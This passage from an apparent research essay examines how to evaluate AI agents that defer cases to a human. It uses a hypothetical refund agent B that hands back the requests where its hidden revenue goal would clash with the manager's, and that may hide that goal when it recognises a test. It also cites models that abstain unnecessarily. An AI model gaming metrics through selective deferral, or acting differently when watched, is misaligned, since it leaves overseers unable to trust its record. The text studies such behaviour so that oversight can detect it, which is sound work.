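The human evidence also does not show that AI agents will respond the same way. Surgeons and centre managers understood how others would judge them and had reputations or budgets to protect, which may not be true of an agent.

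Evaluators can make an AI agent answer the cases it hands back, as the manager can with the requests the refund agent returns. Health researchers couldn't do the same, because a surgeon can't operate on a rejected patient just to complete the record. Dranove and colleagues instead had to infer the effects of selection from trends in other states.

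## Which scores expose selective deferral, and which can still be gamed?

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to selective agreement for scoring systems that can decline a case, and Agents A and B can be used to test them. Both match the manager on 97% of 800 routine refund requests. On 200 contested requests, A would match her 85% of the time and B would match her only 40% of the time, but B hands all of these back. Unless stated otherwise, A decides every request.

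### Stating coverage next to the score

The easiest change is to report coverage beside selective agreement. A's record then shows 94.6% agreement at 100% coverage, and B's shows 97% at 80%. The manager can see that B handed back a fifth of the requests, but she can't see which ones. Another agent could have the same two figures if it handed back 200 requests with unreadable photos and decided every bereavement case as she would have.

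In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) use language models to judge which of two texts people would prefer, and let the models abstain when unsure. They report the models' agreement with people alongside coverage, the share of comparisons the models judged. To set the confidence threshold, they take a sample with known human preferences, start at a very high confidence, and lower the threshold as long as a statistical upper bound on disagreement stays below a chosen limit. On a set of chatbot conversations, the method achieved over 80% agreement with 79.1% coverage. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), which builds on this method, also reports coverage, alongside the share of runs that reached the promised agreement.

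The guarantee covers only the comparisons the models judge. Jung and colleagues found that their models' abstentions closely followed people's judgments of how subjective the comparisons were, so the fifth they did not judge probably included many of the contested ones. B could likewise be certified as reaching at least 95% agreement on the requests it keeps.

Two figures settle a comparison only if both favour the same system. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate component to choose which of a model's answers to release. On trivia questions it raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%, a clear improvement. A has higher coverage than B but also a higher error rate, so the manager needs an exchange rate between the two. Terven and colleagues use a version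 of Chow's rule with a confidence threshold τ, paying 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average score is then

coverage × (selective agreement − τ).

At τ = 0.75, A scores 0.196 and B 0.176. At τ = 0.9, A scores 0.046 and B 0.056. A scores higher when τ is below 0.85, its agreement rate on contested requests, and B scores higher when τ is above it. The combined score therefore shows whether A should keep those requests. B's 40% does not affect the combined score at any value of τ.

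### Comparing agents at the same coverage

Zhang and colleagues use an example to show why comparing models at different coverages is unfair. One model answers 5% of questions and is right on 99% of them, while another answers 80% and is right on 90%. Out of all questions, the first model answers 0.05% wrongly and 4.95% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

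Risk@Cov compares models' error rates at matched coverage. A model that learned to abstain during training has one fixed coverage, but an external confidence filter can be set to give any coverage, so the filter is adjusted until the two models' coverage matches.

Matching coverage removes B's lead. If A also returns its 200 contested requests, both agents score 97% at 80% coverage, so the manager has no reason to prefer either. At 90% coverage, with each agent handling 100 of its contested requests, A would score 95.7% and B 90.7%. But if B's deferral policy is fixed, the manager can only match A to B's coverage, so B determines the level at which they are compared.

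Zhang and colleagues also break the error rate at coverage c into parts:

error rate on kept cases = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the original error rate on all cases, G_ans is the net gain from giving better answers, and G_dis is the share of withheld cases that the original system would have got wrong. They used this to compare ordinary models with models trained to abstain using TruthRL. Averaged over nine combinations of model and question set, G_dis was 84.3% for the TruthRL models and 84.6% for ordinary models with the best confidence filter. The TruthRL models still made fewer errors at matched coverage, because they gave better answers rather than because they chose better when to abstain.

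For the refund agents, G_ans is zero. B's 3% error rate comes from an r₀ of 14.4% and a G_dis of 60%, and A's comes from an r₀ of 5.4% and a G_dis of 15%. These parts show a difference between the agents that matched coverage hides. But an evaluator who looked only at G_dis would conclude that B was four times as good at picking cases to hand back. Calculating either part requires the decisions that the agents withheld.

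### Scoring every possible threshold

Instead of choosing one coverage, an evaluator can average over all of them. Suppose an agent first keeps only the request it is surest of, then the two it is surest of, and so on up to all 1,000. At each coverage c there are two ways to express its errors. Selective risk R(c) divides disagreements on kept cases by the number of kept cases. Generalised risk G(c) divides the same disagreements by the number of all cases, so G(c) = c × R(c). Averaging each over all coverages gives the area under its curve:

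AURC = ∫₀¹ R(c) dc

AUGRC = ∫₀¹ G(c) dc

The usual score for selective classification is AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes AUGRC to replace it and sets five requirements for such a score. The score should depend on both how accurate the classifier is and how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same. Its measure of ranking should reflect how far the ranking is from perfect. It should also work with any confidence score and any measure of error.

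AURC fails the requirements about improvement and ranking because it gives too much weight to confident errors. When the agent keeps few cases, one error makes the selective risk very high. Among 1,000 cases, an error on the case the agent is surest of adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error halfway down the ranking, but twice as much to AUGRC.

In one example from Traub and colleagues, AURC gave a better score to the classifier with lower accuracy and a worse ranking, because the better classifier had made a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. When the researchers ranked 13 confidence measures on six sets of images, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. The flaw also matters for agreement scoring, because a manager's careless slip on an obvious request creates the same kind of confident "error".

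A ranks above B on both areas. The table assumes that each agent is more confident about routine requests than contested ones and orders requests of the same kind at random.

| Score | A | B | Looks better | Needs withheld decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective agreement, own coverage | 94.6% | 97.0% | B | No |
| Selective agreement, both at 80% | 97.0% | 97.0% | Neither | No |
| Generalised risk, own coverage | 5.4% | 2.4% | B | No |
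| AURC | 3.3% | 4.2% | A | Yes |
| AUGRC | 1.7% | 2.6% | A | Yes |
| Generalised risk, full coverage | 5.4% | 14.4% | A | Yes |

B still looks better on generalised risk when each agent is measured at its own coverage, because every deferral counts as harmless. This risk equals 100% minus the system score. At full coverage, it equals 100% minus full agreement, and B looks much worse.

The areas expose B only because they include coverages above 80%; the two curves are identical up to that point. Traub and colleagues suggest calculating a partial AUGRC when some coverages are irrelevant to an application. If the manager did this for coverages up to 80%, reasoning that neither agent would ever decide more cases than that, A and B would tie again.

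Classifier researchers rarely face this problem, because their systems answer every case before a threshold withholds some of the answers. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), for example, calculates both curves for test sets of 1,000 images, from one retained image to all 1,000. If an agent hands over a request without forming a decision, researchers can't draw the rest of the curve.

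Another common score, AUROC, measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. B scores 0.87 and A 0.69, because most of B's mismatches fall in one kind of request that B recognises. AUGRC avoids the mistake of favouring B by including accuracy. But *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that AUGRC always ranks two systems in the same order as AUROC if they are equally accurate on all cases. If two agents both had 85.6% full agreement, AUGRC would therefore give a better score to the one that better predicts its own disagreements with the manager, which is also better able to game selective agreement.

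An average over all thresholds can also misrepresent performance at the threshold in use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) warns that a policy can have a good area under the curve because it does best at 50–70% coverage, but still be the worse choice at 80%. A manager who runs her agent at 80% coverage needs the score at that coverage as well as the area.

### What the system score assumes about the human

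When an independent standard determines the right answer, the system score has to account for the human's mistakes. Researchers often estimate the human's accuracy on each kind of case and apply that estimate to any deferral policy. This assumes that the human's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on which other cases the agent sends.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues tested this assumption in *Too Much of the Same* (2026). They first showed that common deferral methods tend to hand the human disproportionately many cases from one class. In a set of chest X-rays where only about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, three methods handed back 10% of all cases but 38–48% of those with a collapsed lung.

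They then asked people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Smooth galaxies made up 50%, 90% or 10% of the images, depending on the group. Nobody received feedback, and the researchers excluded people who repeatedly left the page, leaving 226 participants. All groups saw images from the same collection, but people did worse on whichever kind was common in their queue. They correctly classified 72% of smooth galaxies when the queue was balanced, 62% when most were smooth, and 79% when few were. Accuracy over the whole queue was 75% in the balanced group and about 65% in the other two.

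Pesenti and colleagues think participants expected a mixture and began to doubt themselves after a run of identical answers, as students do when five multiple-choice answers in a row are "C". Boredom would more likely have made people miss the rare kind. In the unbalanced groups, people who changed their answer after a long run were more often wrong. This analysis was exploratory, so the cause remains uncertain, and the participants were not experts, so the effect on a professional could be smaller.

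The number of deferred cases may matter too. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a person who approves or blocks a programming agent's risky actions. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending all 125 actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64% of the actions reduced this to 42%, even though the agent then approved some dangerous ones itself. Under a system score that assumed a perfect reviewer, sending everything would have looked best, with no dangerous actions getting through.

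Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue and that no real reviewers took part. The same is true of the experiments by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. In one setting, a simulated expert's accuracy rises from 90% to 100% as the expert warms up, then falls towards 70% with fatigue. Their deferral policy, which counts the cases it has already sent, was more accurate at the same coverage than policies that ignore fatigue. They also cite a real radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical.

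In the refund shop, B's queue consists entirely of contested requests, and most of them may deserve the same answer. Suppose an independent auditor would accept 190 of the manager's 200 decisions if the manager were fresh, but only 150 if the queue had tired her or made her doubt herself. B's system score is 97.6% in both cases, because agreement scoring counts all her decisions as correct. The score therefore doesn't measure any harm that B's deferrals do to her judgement.

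The thyroid study assigns deferred images to a separate pathway for review by radiologists and does not count them as correctly classified. This is more cautious than assuming the radiologists are right, but it still leaves out what the classifier would have predicted for those images.

### Scores for each kind of case

An average can improve while results for one group get worse. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed this on five image and text datasets in which models tend to learn a misleading shortcut. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model may look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube yet, many of whom most need a diagnosis.

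When the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but in a task of recognising hair colour in photographs, accuracy fell for the worst-served group. In a language task, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. The models were often confident when wrong about the worst groups, so abstaining on doubtful cases left many of those errors in place. Jones and colleagues also calculated that the worst group would have fared better if each model had made the same number of right and wrong predictions but spread them over the groups at random.

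Separate figures for routine and contested requests would help the manager. B's report would show 97% agreement at 100% coverage for routine requests and no agreement rate for contested ones, since B kept none. She could then see that she has never seen B decide a contested request, but not why B returned them.

B can also fill in the blank to its own advantage. Suppose it recognises 60 contested requests on which its concern for revenue happens to lead to the manager's answer, keeps those and matches her on 57. On contested requests, B now scores 95% at 30% coverage, while A scores 85% at 100% coverage. B looks better than A in the category that the manager created to tell them apart.

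Any category can be gamed this way if the agent can predict its own disagreements within it. Surgeons could get around risk adjustment in the same way. Dividing the 200 contested requests into 20 finer types would make B's choice harder, but each type would have only ten requests, so chance alone would typically move A's rate by about 11 points. A score for the most serious cases has the same weakness if it covers only the kept ones. *Not Just How Much, But Where* measures the error rate on kept cases from classes where mistakes are dangerous. An agent could lower that rate by handing back the cases from those classes that it would get wrong.

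Jones and colleagues had more success changing the model than changing the score. They trained models to be about equally accurate on every group without abstaining, and abstaining then improved accuracy for each group. This training requires someone to label the groups in advance, and the refund agent would also have to decide contested requests during training.

### When disagreement isn't an error

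Full agreement would put A ahead of B, but it counts every disagreement as a mistake. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who work at the discussion site Reddit, argue that this is wrong wherever written rules permit more than one decision. They examined more than 193,000 of a model's decisions to remove or approve posts, none of which took effect. They asked a second language model whether the site's rules supported each decision, and whether the same rules would also have supported the opposite one.

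In a sample that resembled ordinary traffic, the model's agreement with human moderators was 45.7% on F1, which combines precision and recall as Ask-F1 does. The rules supported 92.3% of its decisions. In a second sample with more contested posts, the figures were 54.3% and 87.3%. In both samples, when the model approved a post that moderators had removed, the rules supported approval about 80% of the time.

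These gaps of 33 to 47 points are partly due to comparing different kinds of score, since F1 ignores the posts that both model and moderators approved. In the second sample, the model disagreed with moderators on 6,760 of 19,899 decisions, so plain agreement was 66% and the gap is still large, at about 21 points. The second model classed only 1,311 of these disagreements as errors.

Showing the second model the full rules instead of only their titles reduced the ambiguity. Across 37,286 decisions from one large Reddit community, the share of cases where the rules supported either answer fell from 18.2% to 7.4%. The method's main weakness is that it relies on a language model's reading of the rules. O'Herlihy and Català compared the model's ratings with those of 121 people, but on only 30 cases, where the correlation was 0.66.

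The trap gives even an honest agent a reason to hand back requests where the rules allow either answer, because the manager will count one answer as wrong.

Scoring agents by whether the rules support their decisions would remove that reason, but it would also hide B's goal. Suppose the shop's policy sets a deadline for returns but lets staff make exceptions. The rules then support both refusing the bereaved customer and refunding her, so A and B could each score close to 100% on contested requests. The manager would learn that B follows the rules, but not that it uses the discretion they allow to protect revenue.

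### How much would people agree?

Agreement on contested cases is easier to interpret with a human baseline, so Turan recommends judging an agent against the level of agreement that reviewers reach with one another. To illustrate the method, a language model played three reviewers who sorted the 125 programming actions into safe, needing approval and blocked. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One reviewer called 87 actions safe and another only 45. Because the reviewers were simulated, these results are little evidence of how far people would agree.

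For the refund agents, the manager could ask a colleague to decide the same 1,000 requests. Suppose the colleague agrees with her on 98% of the routine requests and 80% of the contested ones, or 94.4% overall. A's 85% agreement on contested requests then looks like ordinary human disagreement, while B's 40% does not. The colleague and the agent have to be compared on the same cases, however. The colleague does better than B on the 800 requests that B kept, but B's 97% selective agreement would look better than the colleague's if it were compared with the overall 94.4%.

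A colleague may have different priorities from the manager, and an agent that has learned hers could match her decisions more often than the colleague does, so the colleague's agreement rate isn't an upper limit either. The manager's own consistency is a better guide to the limit. If she would decide each contested request the same way nine times out of ten, two of her own decisions on the same request would match 82% of the time, and an agent that always chose her usual answer would match her 90% of the time. A is already close to that 90% limit.

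## How can an evaluator find out what the agent would have decided?

Agent A scores higher than Agent B on full agreement, but calculating that score requires decisions that B never recorded. An evaluator can try to estimate those decisions from the ones B did make, or require B to record some of them. Estimation works only if B sometimes keeps the kinds of request it usually hands back. If B always hands them back under a fixed rule, the evaluator has to require B to record some decisions on them.

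### Treating deferrals as missing data

Choe and colleagues treat an abstention as a missing value, meaning that the system has a prediction but the evaluator can't see it. They prove that the evaluator can recover the system's counterfactual score from the visible decisions if two conditions hold. Under agreement scoring, that score is the same as full agreement.

One condition is that, among requests with the same content, whether the agent defers is unrelated to whether its decision would have matched the manager's. This is weaker than the assumption Manski criticises, because the agent may still defer hard requests more often than easy ones. Choe and colleagues show that the condition holds whenever the evaluation data are independent of the agent's training data. The agent's answer to a given request is fixed, so only the manager's decision is uncertain, and an agent that has never seen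 that decision can't use it when choosing whether to defer.

That proof assumes the agent has a single answer to each request, but a language model may draft a refund on one run and a refusal on the next. Suppose B keeps the bereaved customer's request when it drafts a refund and hands it back when it drafts a refusal. If the manager would grant the refund, every decision B keeps on such requests matches hers, and the drafted refusals never appear in the record. The condition then fails even though B has never seen her decisions.

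The other condition, called positivity, is that the agent has at least some minimum chance of answering each request. Suppose B kept each contested request with a probability of 10%. It would keep about 20 of the 200 and match the manager on about 8. Each kept request represents ten contested requests, so the evaluator can estimate 80 matches among the 200. Adding the 776 matches on routine requests gives the correct full agreement of 85.6%.

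B actually returns every contested request, so it makes no decisions on them to multiply, and the manager has only the bounds of 77.6% and 97.6%. An agent that follows Chow's rule also makes no decisions on the cases it defers, so positivity fails even for a well-designed deferral policy.

### Estimating the missing decisions

When positivity does hold, an evaluator rarely knows how likely the agent was to keep each request and has to estimate that too. Choe and colleagues use a method called doubly robust estimation, which works as follows:

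1. Split the requests into two halves.
2. On one half, fit a model of how likely the agent is to keep a request, k(x), and another of how likely a kept request is to match the manager's decision, m(x), where x is the content of the request.
3. On the other half, use m(x) to predict the chance of a match on every request, including the deferred ones.
4. For each kept request, work out how far the prediction was off and divide the difference by k(x). Add the result to the prediction.
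5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average over all requests.

As a formula, the estimate is the average of

m(x) + (kept ÷ k(x)) · (match − m(x)),

where "kept" is 1 for a kept request and 0 for a deferred one, and "match" is 1 or 0. Return to the version of B that keeps a tenth of its contested requests, and suppose m(x) wrongly puts the chance of a match at 50%. The predictions add up to 100 matches among the 200. On the 20 kept requests they add up to 10, but only 8 matched. Dividing the shortfall of 2 by 0.1 gives 20, and subtracting this from 100 gives the correct 80. If m(x) had been right at 40%, there would have been no shortfall, and a wrong k(x) would have done no damage. The method's bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it disappears if either model is right.

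Choe and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which two classifiers abstained 80% of the time near their decision boundaries and 20% of the time elsewhere. They drew 2,000 cases, calculated a 95% interval for the difference in accuracy, and repeated this 1,000 times. A sound interval should miss the true difference in about 5% of runs. These are the results when a flexible combination of learning methods supplied the two models:

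| Method | Runs that missed the true difference | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the missing scores alone | 91% | 0.01 |
| Weighting of the kept cases alone | 3% | 0.12 |
| Doubly robust | 5% | 0.06 |

Intervals based on predictions alone were very narrow and usually missed the true value. The doubly robust method's intervals also missed it in essentially every run when both of its models were linear and couldn't fit the curved patterns in the data. The method also became less reliable once the minimum chance of an answer dropped below about 20%, though that limit depends on the problem.

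Choe and colleagues also compared pairs of classifiers on 5,000 real images. In two comparisons the hidden predictions were equally good, and both intervals included zero. In the third, the true difference was −0.029, and the interval ran from −0.051 to −0.028. One of the equal pairs used fixed confidence thresholds and so violated positivity. They explain that the method gave the right answer for that pair only because the two classifiers happened to abstain on similar images and to have similar scores on them. If the hidden scores had been very different, an evaluator could not have known it from the visible record.

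Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, consider random deferral an impractical assumption and propose regression discontinuity for fixed thresholds, which compares cases just on either side of the threshold. If an agent defers whenever its confidence is below 90%, requests at 89.9% and 90.1% should be about equally hard. The agent's accuracy on requests it kept just above the threshold then indicates how it would have done on those it deferred just below. This assumes that accuracy doesn't jump at the threshold, which the evaluator can't verify, and it shows nothing about requests far from the threshold. In their tests on four real datasets, most of these local estimates were not statistically significant, partly because the test sets were small. B's confidence is about 97% on routine requests and 40% on contested ones, so it has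 no requests to compare near any sensible threshold.

### Forcing a random sample of answers

The evaluator can supply the randomness that the agent lacks. Choe and colleagues suggest that regulators require vendors to reveal the hidden decision on an agreed minimum share of the cases their systems decline. In the refund shop, the procedure could run like this:

1. B handles each request as usual and chooses whether to hand it back.
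2. After B has handed a request back, a random draw that B can't influence settles whether it must also record a decision.
3. The system stores this forced answer without carrying it out or showing it to the manager.
4. The manager decides the request herself.
5. The evaluator compares the two decisions and divides each match by the probability that the draw would pick that request.

Suppose the draw picks 40 of the 200 deferred requests, so each had a 20% chance of being picked. B's answer matches the manager's decision on 16 of the 40. Each match counts as 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, which gives an estimated 80 matches among the 200. Estimated full agreement is therefore (776 + 80) ÷ 1,000, or 85.6%.

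Agreement on the forced answers is 40%, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 40), or 7.7 percentage points. Deferred requests are a fifth of the total, so the standard error of full agreement is about 1.5 points, and the 95% interval is about 82.6% to 88.6%. This treats agreement on the kept requests as known, because the manager has reviewed all 800. If she wants to predict future weeks with the same mix of requests, the 97% is also an estimate, and the interval widens to about 82.4% to 88.8%. Both intervals exclude A's 94.6%, which was within the bounds.

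The division matters when some requests are more likely to be picked than others. Suppose 40 of the deferred requests involve a bereavement and the manager wants to look at them closely, so the draw picks half of them (20) and an eighth of the other 160 (also 20). If B matches her on 4 of the bereavement requests and 9 of the others, she should count 4 × 2 + 9 × 8 = 80 matches. Scaling up the 13 matches out of 40 would give 65 matches and put full agreement at 84.1%, which is too low because bereavement requests are overrepresented in the sample and B matches her less often on them.

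Making B answer the requests it defers takes almost none of the manager's time, since she decides those requests anyway. However, she must decide before she sees B's answer, or she may lean towards it. She may do the same with the requests B kept if she sees its decisions while reviewing them. To avoid this, she could have some kept requests mixed into her queue, unlabelled, and decide them afresh. This would also break up the long runs of similar cases that distorted people's judgement in Pesenti and colleagues' galaxy experiment.

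### Recording an answer to everything

An evaluator could instead require the agent to decide every request before it may defer. This would remove sampling error on the deferred requests and the need for weights. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment, each model saw its own prediction before choosing whether to escalate. However, seeing the prediction may affect that choice. For example, an agent that has just written a refusal to a bereaved customer may become more likely to hand the request back.

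An evaluator can avoid this by asking the same questions in separate sessions, first without and then with the option to defer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, and recorded their answers and confidence. They then asked the questions again with that option. Confidence in the first round predicted which questions the models declined in the second, and its effect was roughly ten times as large as those of the other explanations they tested, such as the question's subject. In one model, directly raising the internal confidence signal made the model abstain less, and lowering it made the model abstain more. The two rounds show what a model answers when it can't abstain and which questions it declines when it can. If a model samples its answers,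 however, its decision in the first session may differ from the one it was about to make when it deferred in the second.

The main reason to prefer a random sample is the work each answer takes. A refund decision takes one short run, but a programming agent might need an hour to produce an answer that nobody will use. Palomba and colleagues note that calling a model can also have side effects or disclose sensitive data, and that a system's owner may be reluctant to share unused predictions with an outside auditor. An agent that acts in several steps would need a simulated environment, so that a forced answer doesn't trigger a real payment.

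Recorded answers can show whether an agent needed to defer. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports a test in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, had to answer questions it had abstained on. It got 10.94% of them right on average, compared with 53.84% of the questions it had chosen to answer. Che and colleagues' collapsed model, by contrast, was usually right when they forced it to answer, so it had declined questions unnecessarily. The Qwen3-8B result shows that the model could distinguish hard questions from easy ones, but it doesn't show why the model abstained.

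When Palomba and colleagues had both the model's and the human's answers to the deferred cases, they measured the difference in accuracy between the two. For photographs of galaxies, deferral made the results worse whenever the model kept less than 70% of the cases. For chest X-rays, deferral raised accuracy on male patients' deferred cases by up to 26 percentage points but had no statistically significant effect for female patients. They could not have found either result from the system's overall accuracy alone.

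An evaluator who has the answers can still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Choe and colleagues discuss an earlier measure of classification quality that adds the number of right answers on kept cases to the number of wrong answers on declined ones. Like Zhang and colleagues' G_dis, it gives B the higher score. B scores 89.6%, from 776 matches on kept requests and 120 mismatches on deferred ones, while A would score 80.6% if it deferred the same 200 requests as B.

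### Agents that ask for too little help

Random checks can also expose the opposite fault, where the agent acts alone when it should have sought support. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies when an agent should seek support, such as a person's advice, extra information or a tool. Its central measure, the missed-support error, is the share of cases the agent handled alone among those where support would have improved the result.

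They look for the policy that seeks support as rarely as possible while keeping this error below a chosen limit. Every request for support counts equally, so the best policy asks for support whenever the probability that it will help exceeds a threshold, set low enough to keep the error within the limit. If the manager is right by definition, support helps exactly when the agent would have disagreed with her, so the policy again defers the requests on which the agent and manager are most likely to disagree.

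A low missed-support error also doesn't show that an agent shares the manager's goals. B would disagree with the manager on 144 of the 1,000 requests but decides only 24 of these itself, so its missed-support error is about 17%. A disagrees on only 54, but it decides every request itself, so its error is 100%.

An agent that acts alone never learns whether support would have helped. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, SOS, deals with this by sometimes asking for support at random. It gives each case a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely support is to help. If the score reaches the current threshold, the agent gets support. If not, it still gets support with a small probability μ. The algorithm then adjusts the threshold after each case in which support helped:

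- If the score was at or above the threshold, the threshold rises by ηα.
- If the score was below it, the threshold falls by η(1 − μ − α)/μ.

Here α is the chosen limit on the missed-support error and η sets the step size. With μ = 0.1, α = 0.2 and η = 0.01, a useful request above the threshold raises the threshold by 0.002, while a random check that uncovers a missed case lowers it by 0.07. The second step is larger because only one in ten low-scoring cases is checked, so each miss found represents about ten. The refund procedure uses the same weighting.

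Kiyani and colleagues prove that, whatever the data look like, the error stays below α plus a margin that shrinks as there are more cases in which support would have helped. With μ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the margin is more than 60 percentage points after 1,000 such cases and about 6 points after 100,000. In their experiments, the error settled near its target much sooner than the proof guarantees.

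The experiments covered medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics, with three language models on each. The researchers first let each model choose when to seek support, then set SOS to match that model's missed-support error. A version of SOS that learned its scores from the text of the task needed less support than the model on its own in all 12 combinations of task and model, and a version that began with the model's own confidence did so in 11.

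Left to themselves, the models made both kinds of mistake. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked for help on 65% of the mathematics problems, although help turned a wrong answer into a right one on only 4%, and it failed to ask on 14% of the problems where help would have corrected its answer. Qwen-2.5-7B asked for more information in 23% of the medical cases and failed to ask in 71% of those where the information would have corrected its diagnosis. The mathematics prompt encouraged asking if there was "any doubt", which may explain some of Gemini's requests. None of the help came from people; a stronger language model gave the advice on mathematics, for example.

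SOS randomly adds help on cases the agent would have kept, so it detects when the agent defers too little. Detecting too much deferral requires randomly sampling the agent's own answers on cases it deferred. The basic version of SOS already produces an answer before seeking support, and an evaluator could use those answers to see which requests for help were unnecessary. But Kiyani and colleagues also allow a version that skips this step, and an evaluator who uses it would have to make the agent answer some of the cases it deferred.

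### Can the evaluator trust a forced answer?

An agent may notice that an answer is only for the record and decide differently. If B wants to hide its concern for revenue, it can refund every bereaved customer in the test. The evaluator can make this harder by removing the option to defer from randomly chosen requests before the agent sees them, so that they look like ordinary work. This helps only if the shop often runs the agent without the option. Otherwise the missing option could give the test away. Most of the chosen requests will be routine, so matching the precision of the 40 forced answers would take more than 500 of them. An agent that recognises every test and always hides its goal would still pass, and its forced answers would at best give an upper limit on its real agreement.

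The wording of a demand for an answer may change the answer, even when the agent has nothing to hide. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a user's insistence on a claim raised one model's abstention rate by 41 percentage points when the evidence was neutral, while a confident earlier statement from the assistant lowered another model's rate by 32 points. The insistent user also asked the models to confirm the claim, so some of the extra abstentions may only mean that they couldn't. To check for an effect of wording, the evaluator can make the same demand on some requests the agent had kept. If B still matches the manager on about 97 out of 100 of these, the wording is unlikely to explain a 40% match rate on the deferred ones.

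That check would also reveal some cases where the agent puts less effort into forced answers than into real decisions. An agent might look up the customer's order history before a real decision but guess when nothing depends on the result, particularly if forced answers never affected its reward in training. But routine requests need little effort, so carelessness might show only on the contested ones. The evaluator should therefore give the agent the same tools and time for forced answers as for real decisions, score both the same way, and compare how much work the agent did on each.

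A random sample can easily miss rare kinds of request. If 1% of the deferred requests are of a dangerous kind, a random sample of 40 will contain none of them about two times in three. The manager can sample the kinds she worries about at a higher rate and weight the results accordingly, but she is still limited by how many such requests arrive. Estimating an agreement rate near 40% to within 15 points takes about 40 forced answers. If four such requests arrive each week, that takes ten weeks even if she forces an answer to every one. If she looks at the results every week and stops when she likes them, an ordinary 95% interval will be wrong too often. Choe and colleagues provide wider intervals that remain valid, given enough data, however often she looks.

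The manager's own decisions may also vary from day to day. Suppose she gives her usual answer to a contested yes-or-no request nine times out of ten. If B's answer matches her usual one on a share q of these requests, its measured agreement is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q). A measured agreement of 40% for B therefore means that it matches her usual answer on 37.5% of them, and 85% for A means that it matches on about 94%. Her inconsistency makes the two agents look more alike than they are. She can estimate it by deciding some of the deferred requests again a few weeks later, without looking at her earlier decisions. If she often contradicts herself on one kind of request, more forced answers won't show whether the agent agrees with her until she has settled what she wants.

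## Can incentives make an agent defer honestly?

Forced answers show what an agent would have decided, but they don't change its reasons for deferring. A designer can try to change those reasons by scoring the agent so that it does best when it hands back only the requests the manager wants to see. The simplest way is to penalize each deferral. In more elaborate schemes, the agent reports how sure it is and is rewarded for honesty.

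### A price on each deferral

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for disagreeing with the manager and d points for deferring. It then scores best by handing back the requests on which its chance of disagreeing is above d. That chance is 3% for both agents on routine requests. On contested requests it is 15% for A and 60% for B, so their behaviour depends on d as follows.

| Price of a deferral, d | A hands back | B hands back |
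|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Everything | Everything |
| 0.03 to 0.15 | Contested requests | Contested requests |
| 0.15 to 0.60 | Nothing | Contested requests |
| Above 0.60 | Nothing | Nothing |

When the penalty d for each deferral is between 0.15 and 0.60, the manager can tell the agents apart by which requests they return, even though B still decides no contested requests. The score also correctly ranks A above B. At d = 0.3, over 1,000 requests, A loses 54 points on its disagreements, while B loses 84 points, 24 on routine requests and 60 on deferrals. At d = 0.1, both would lose 44 points.

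But the manager's costs of £3 for reading a request and £30 for a wrong decision imply a price of 0.1. At 0.3, A keeps 200 contested requests and gets 30 of them wrong, which costs £900. Reading all 200 would have cost £600, so learning that she has A costs the manager an extra £300. At a price above 0.60, B would also decide the contested requests and reveal its goal, but its 120 wrong decisions would cost £3,600.

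The calculation assumes that each agent estimates its chance of disagreeing correctly and maximises its score. If A underestimated its accuracy on contested requests by 38 points, as one of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's models did on some loan applications, it would estimate a 53% chance of disagreeing and hand those requests back at d = 0.3, as B does. An agent that defers out of habit may also ignore a change in d until someone retrains it.

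A penalty for handing cases back also applies when an agent is honestly uncertain. Suppose a third agent shares the manager's goal but doesn't yet know how she treats late returns, and has a 50% chance of disagreeing with her on each contested request. At d = 0.3, it hands all 200 back and loses 60 points, the same as B. If its chance of disagreeing were 25%, it would decide the requests itself, although the manager would want to see any request where that chance is above 10%.

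She can leave the price at 0.1, rather than distort it, if the agent drafts a decision on every request and she judges it on all the drafts. B then returns the contested requests, as she wants, but doing so no longer improves the figure she uses to judge it. This works only if the drafts are sincere.

### Paying for an honest report of confidence

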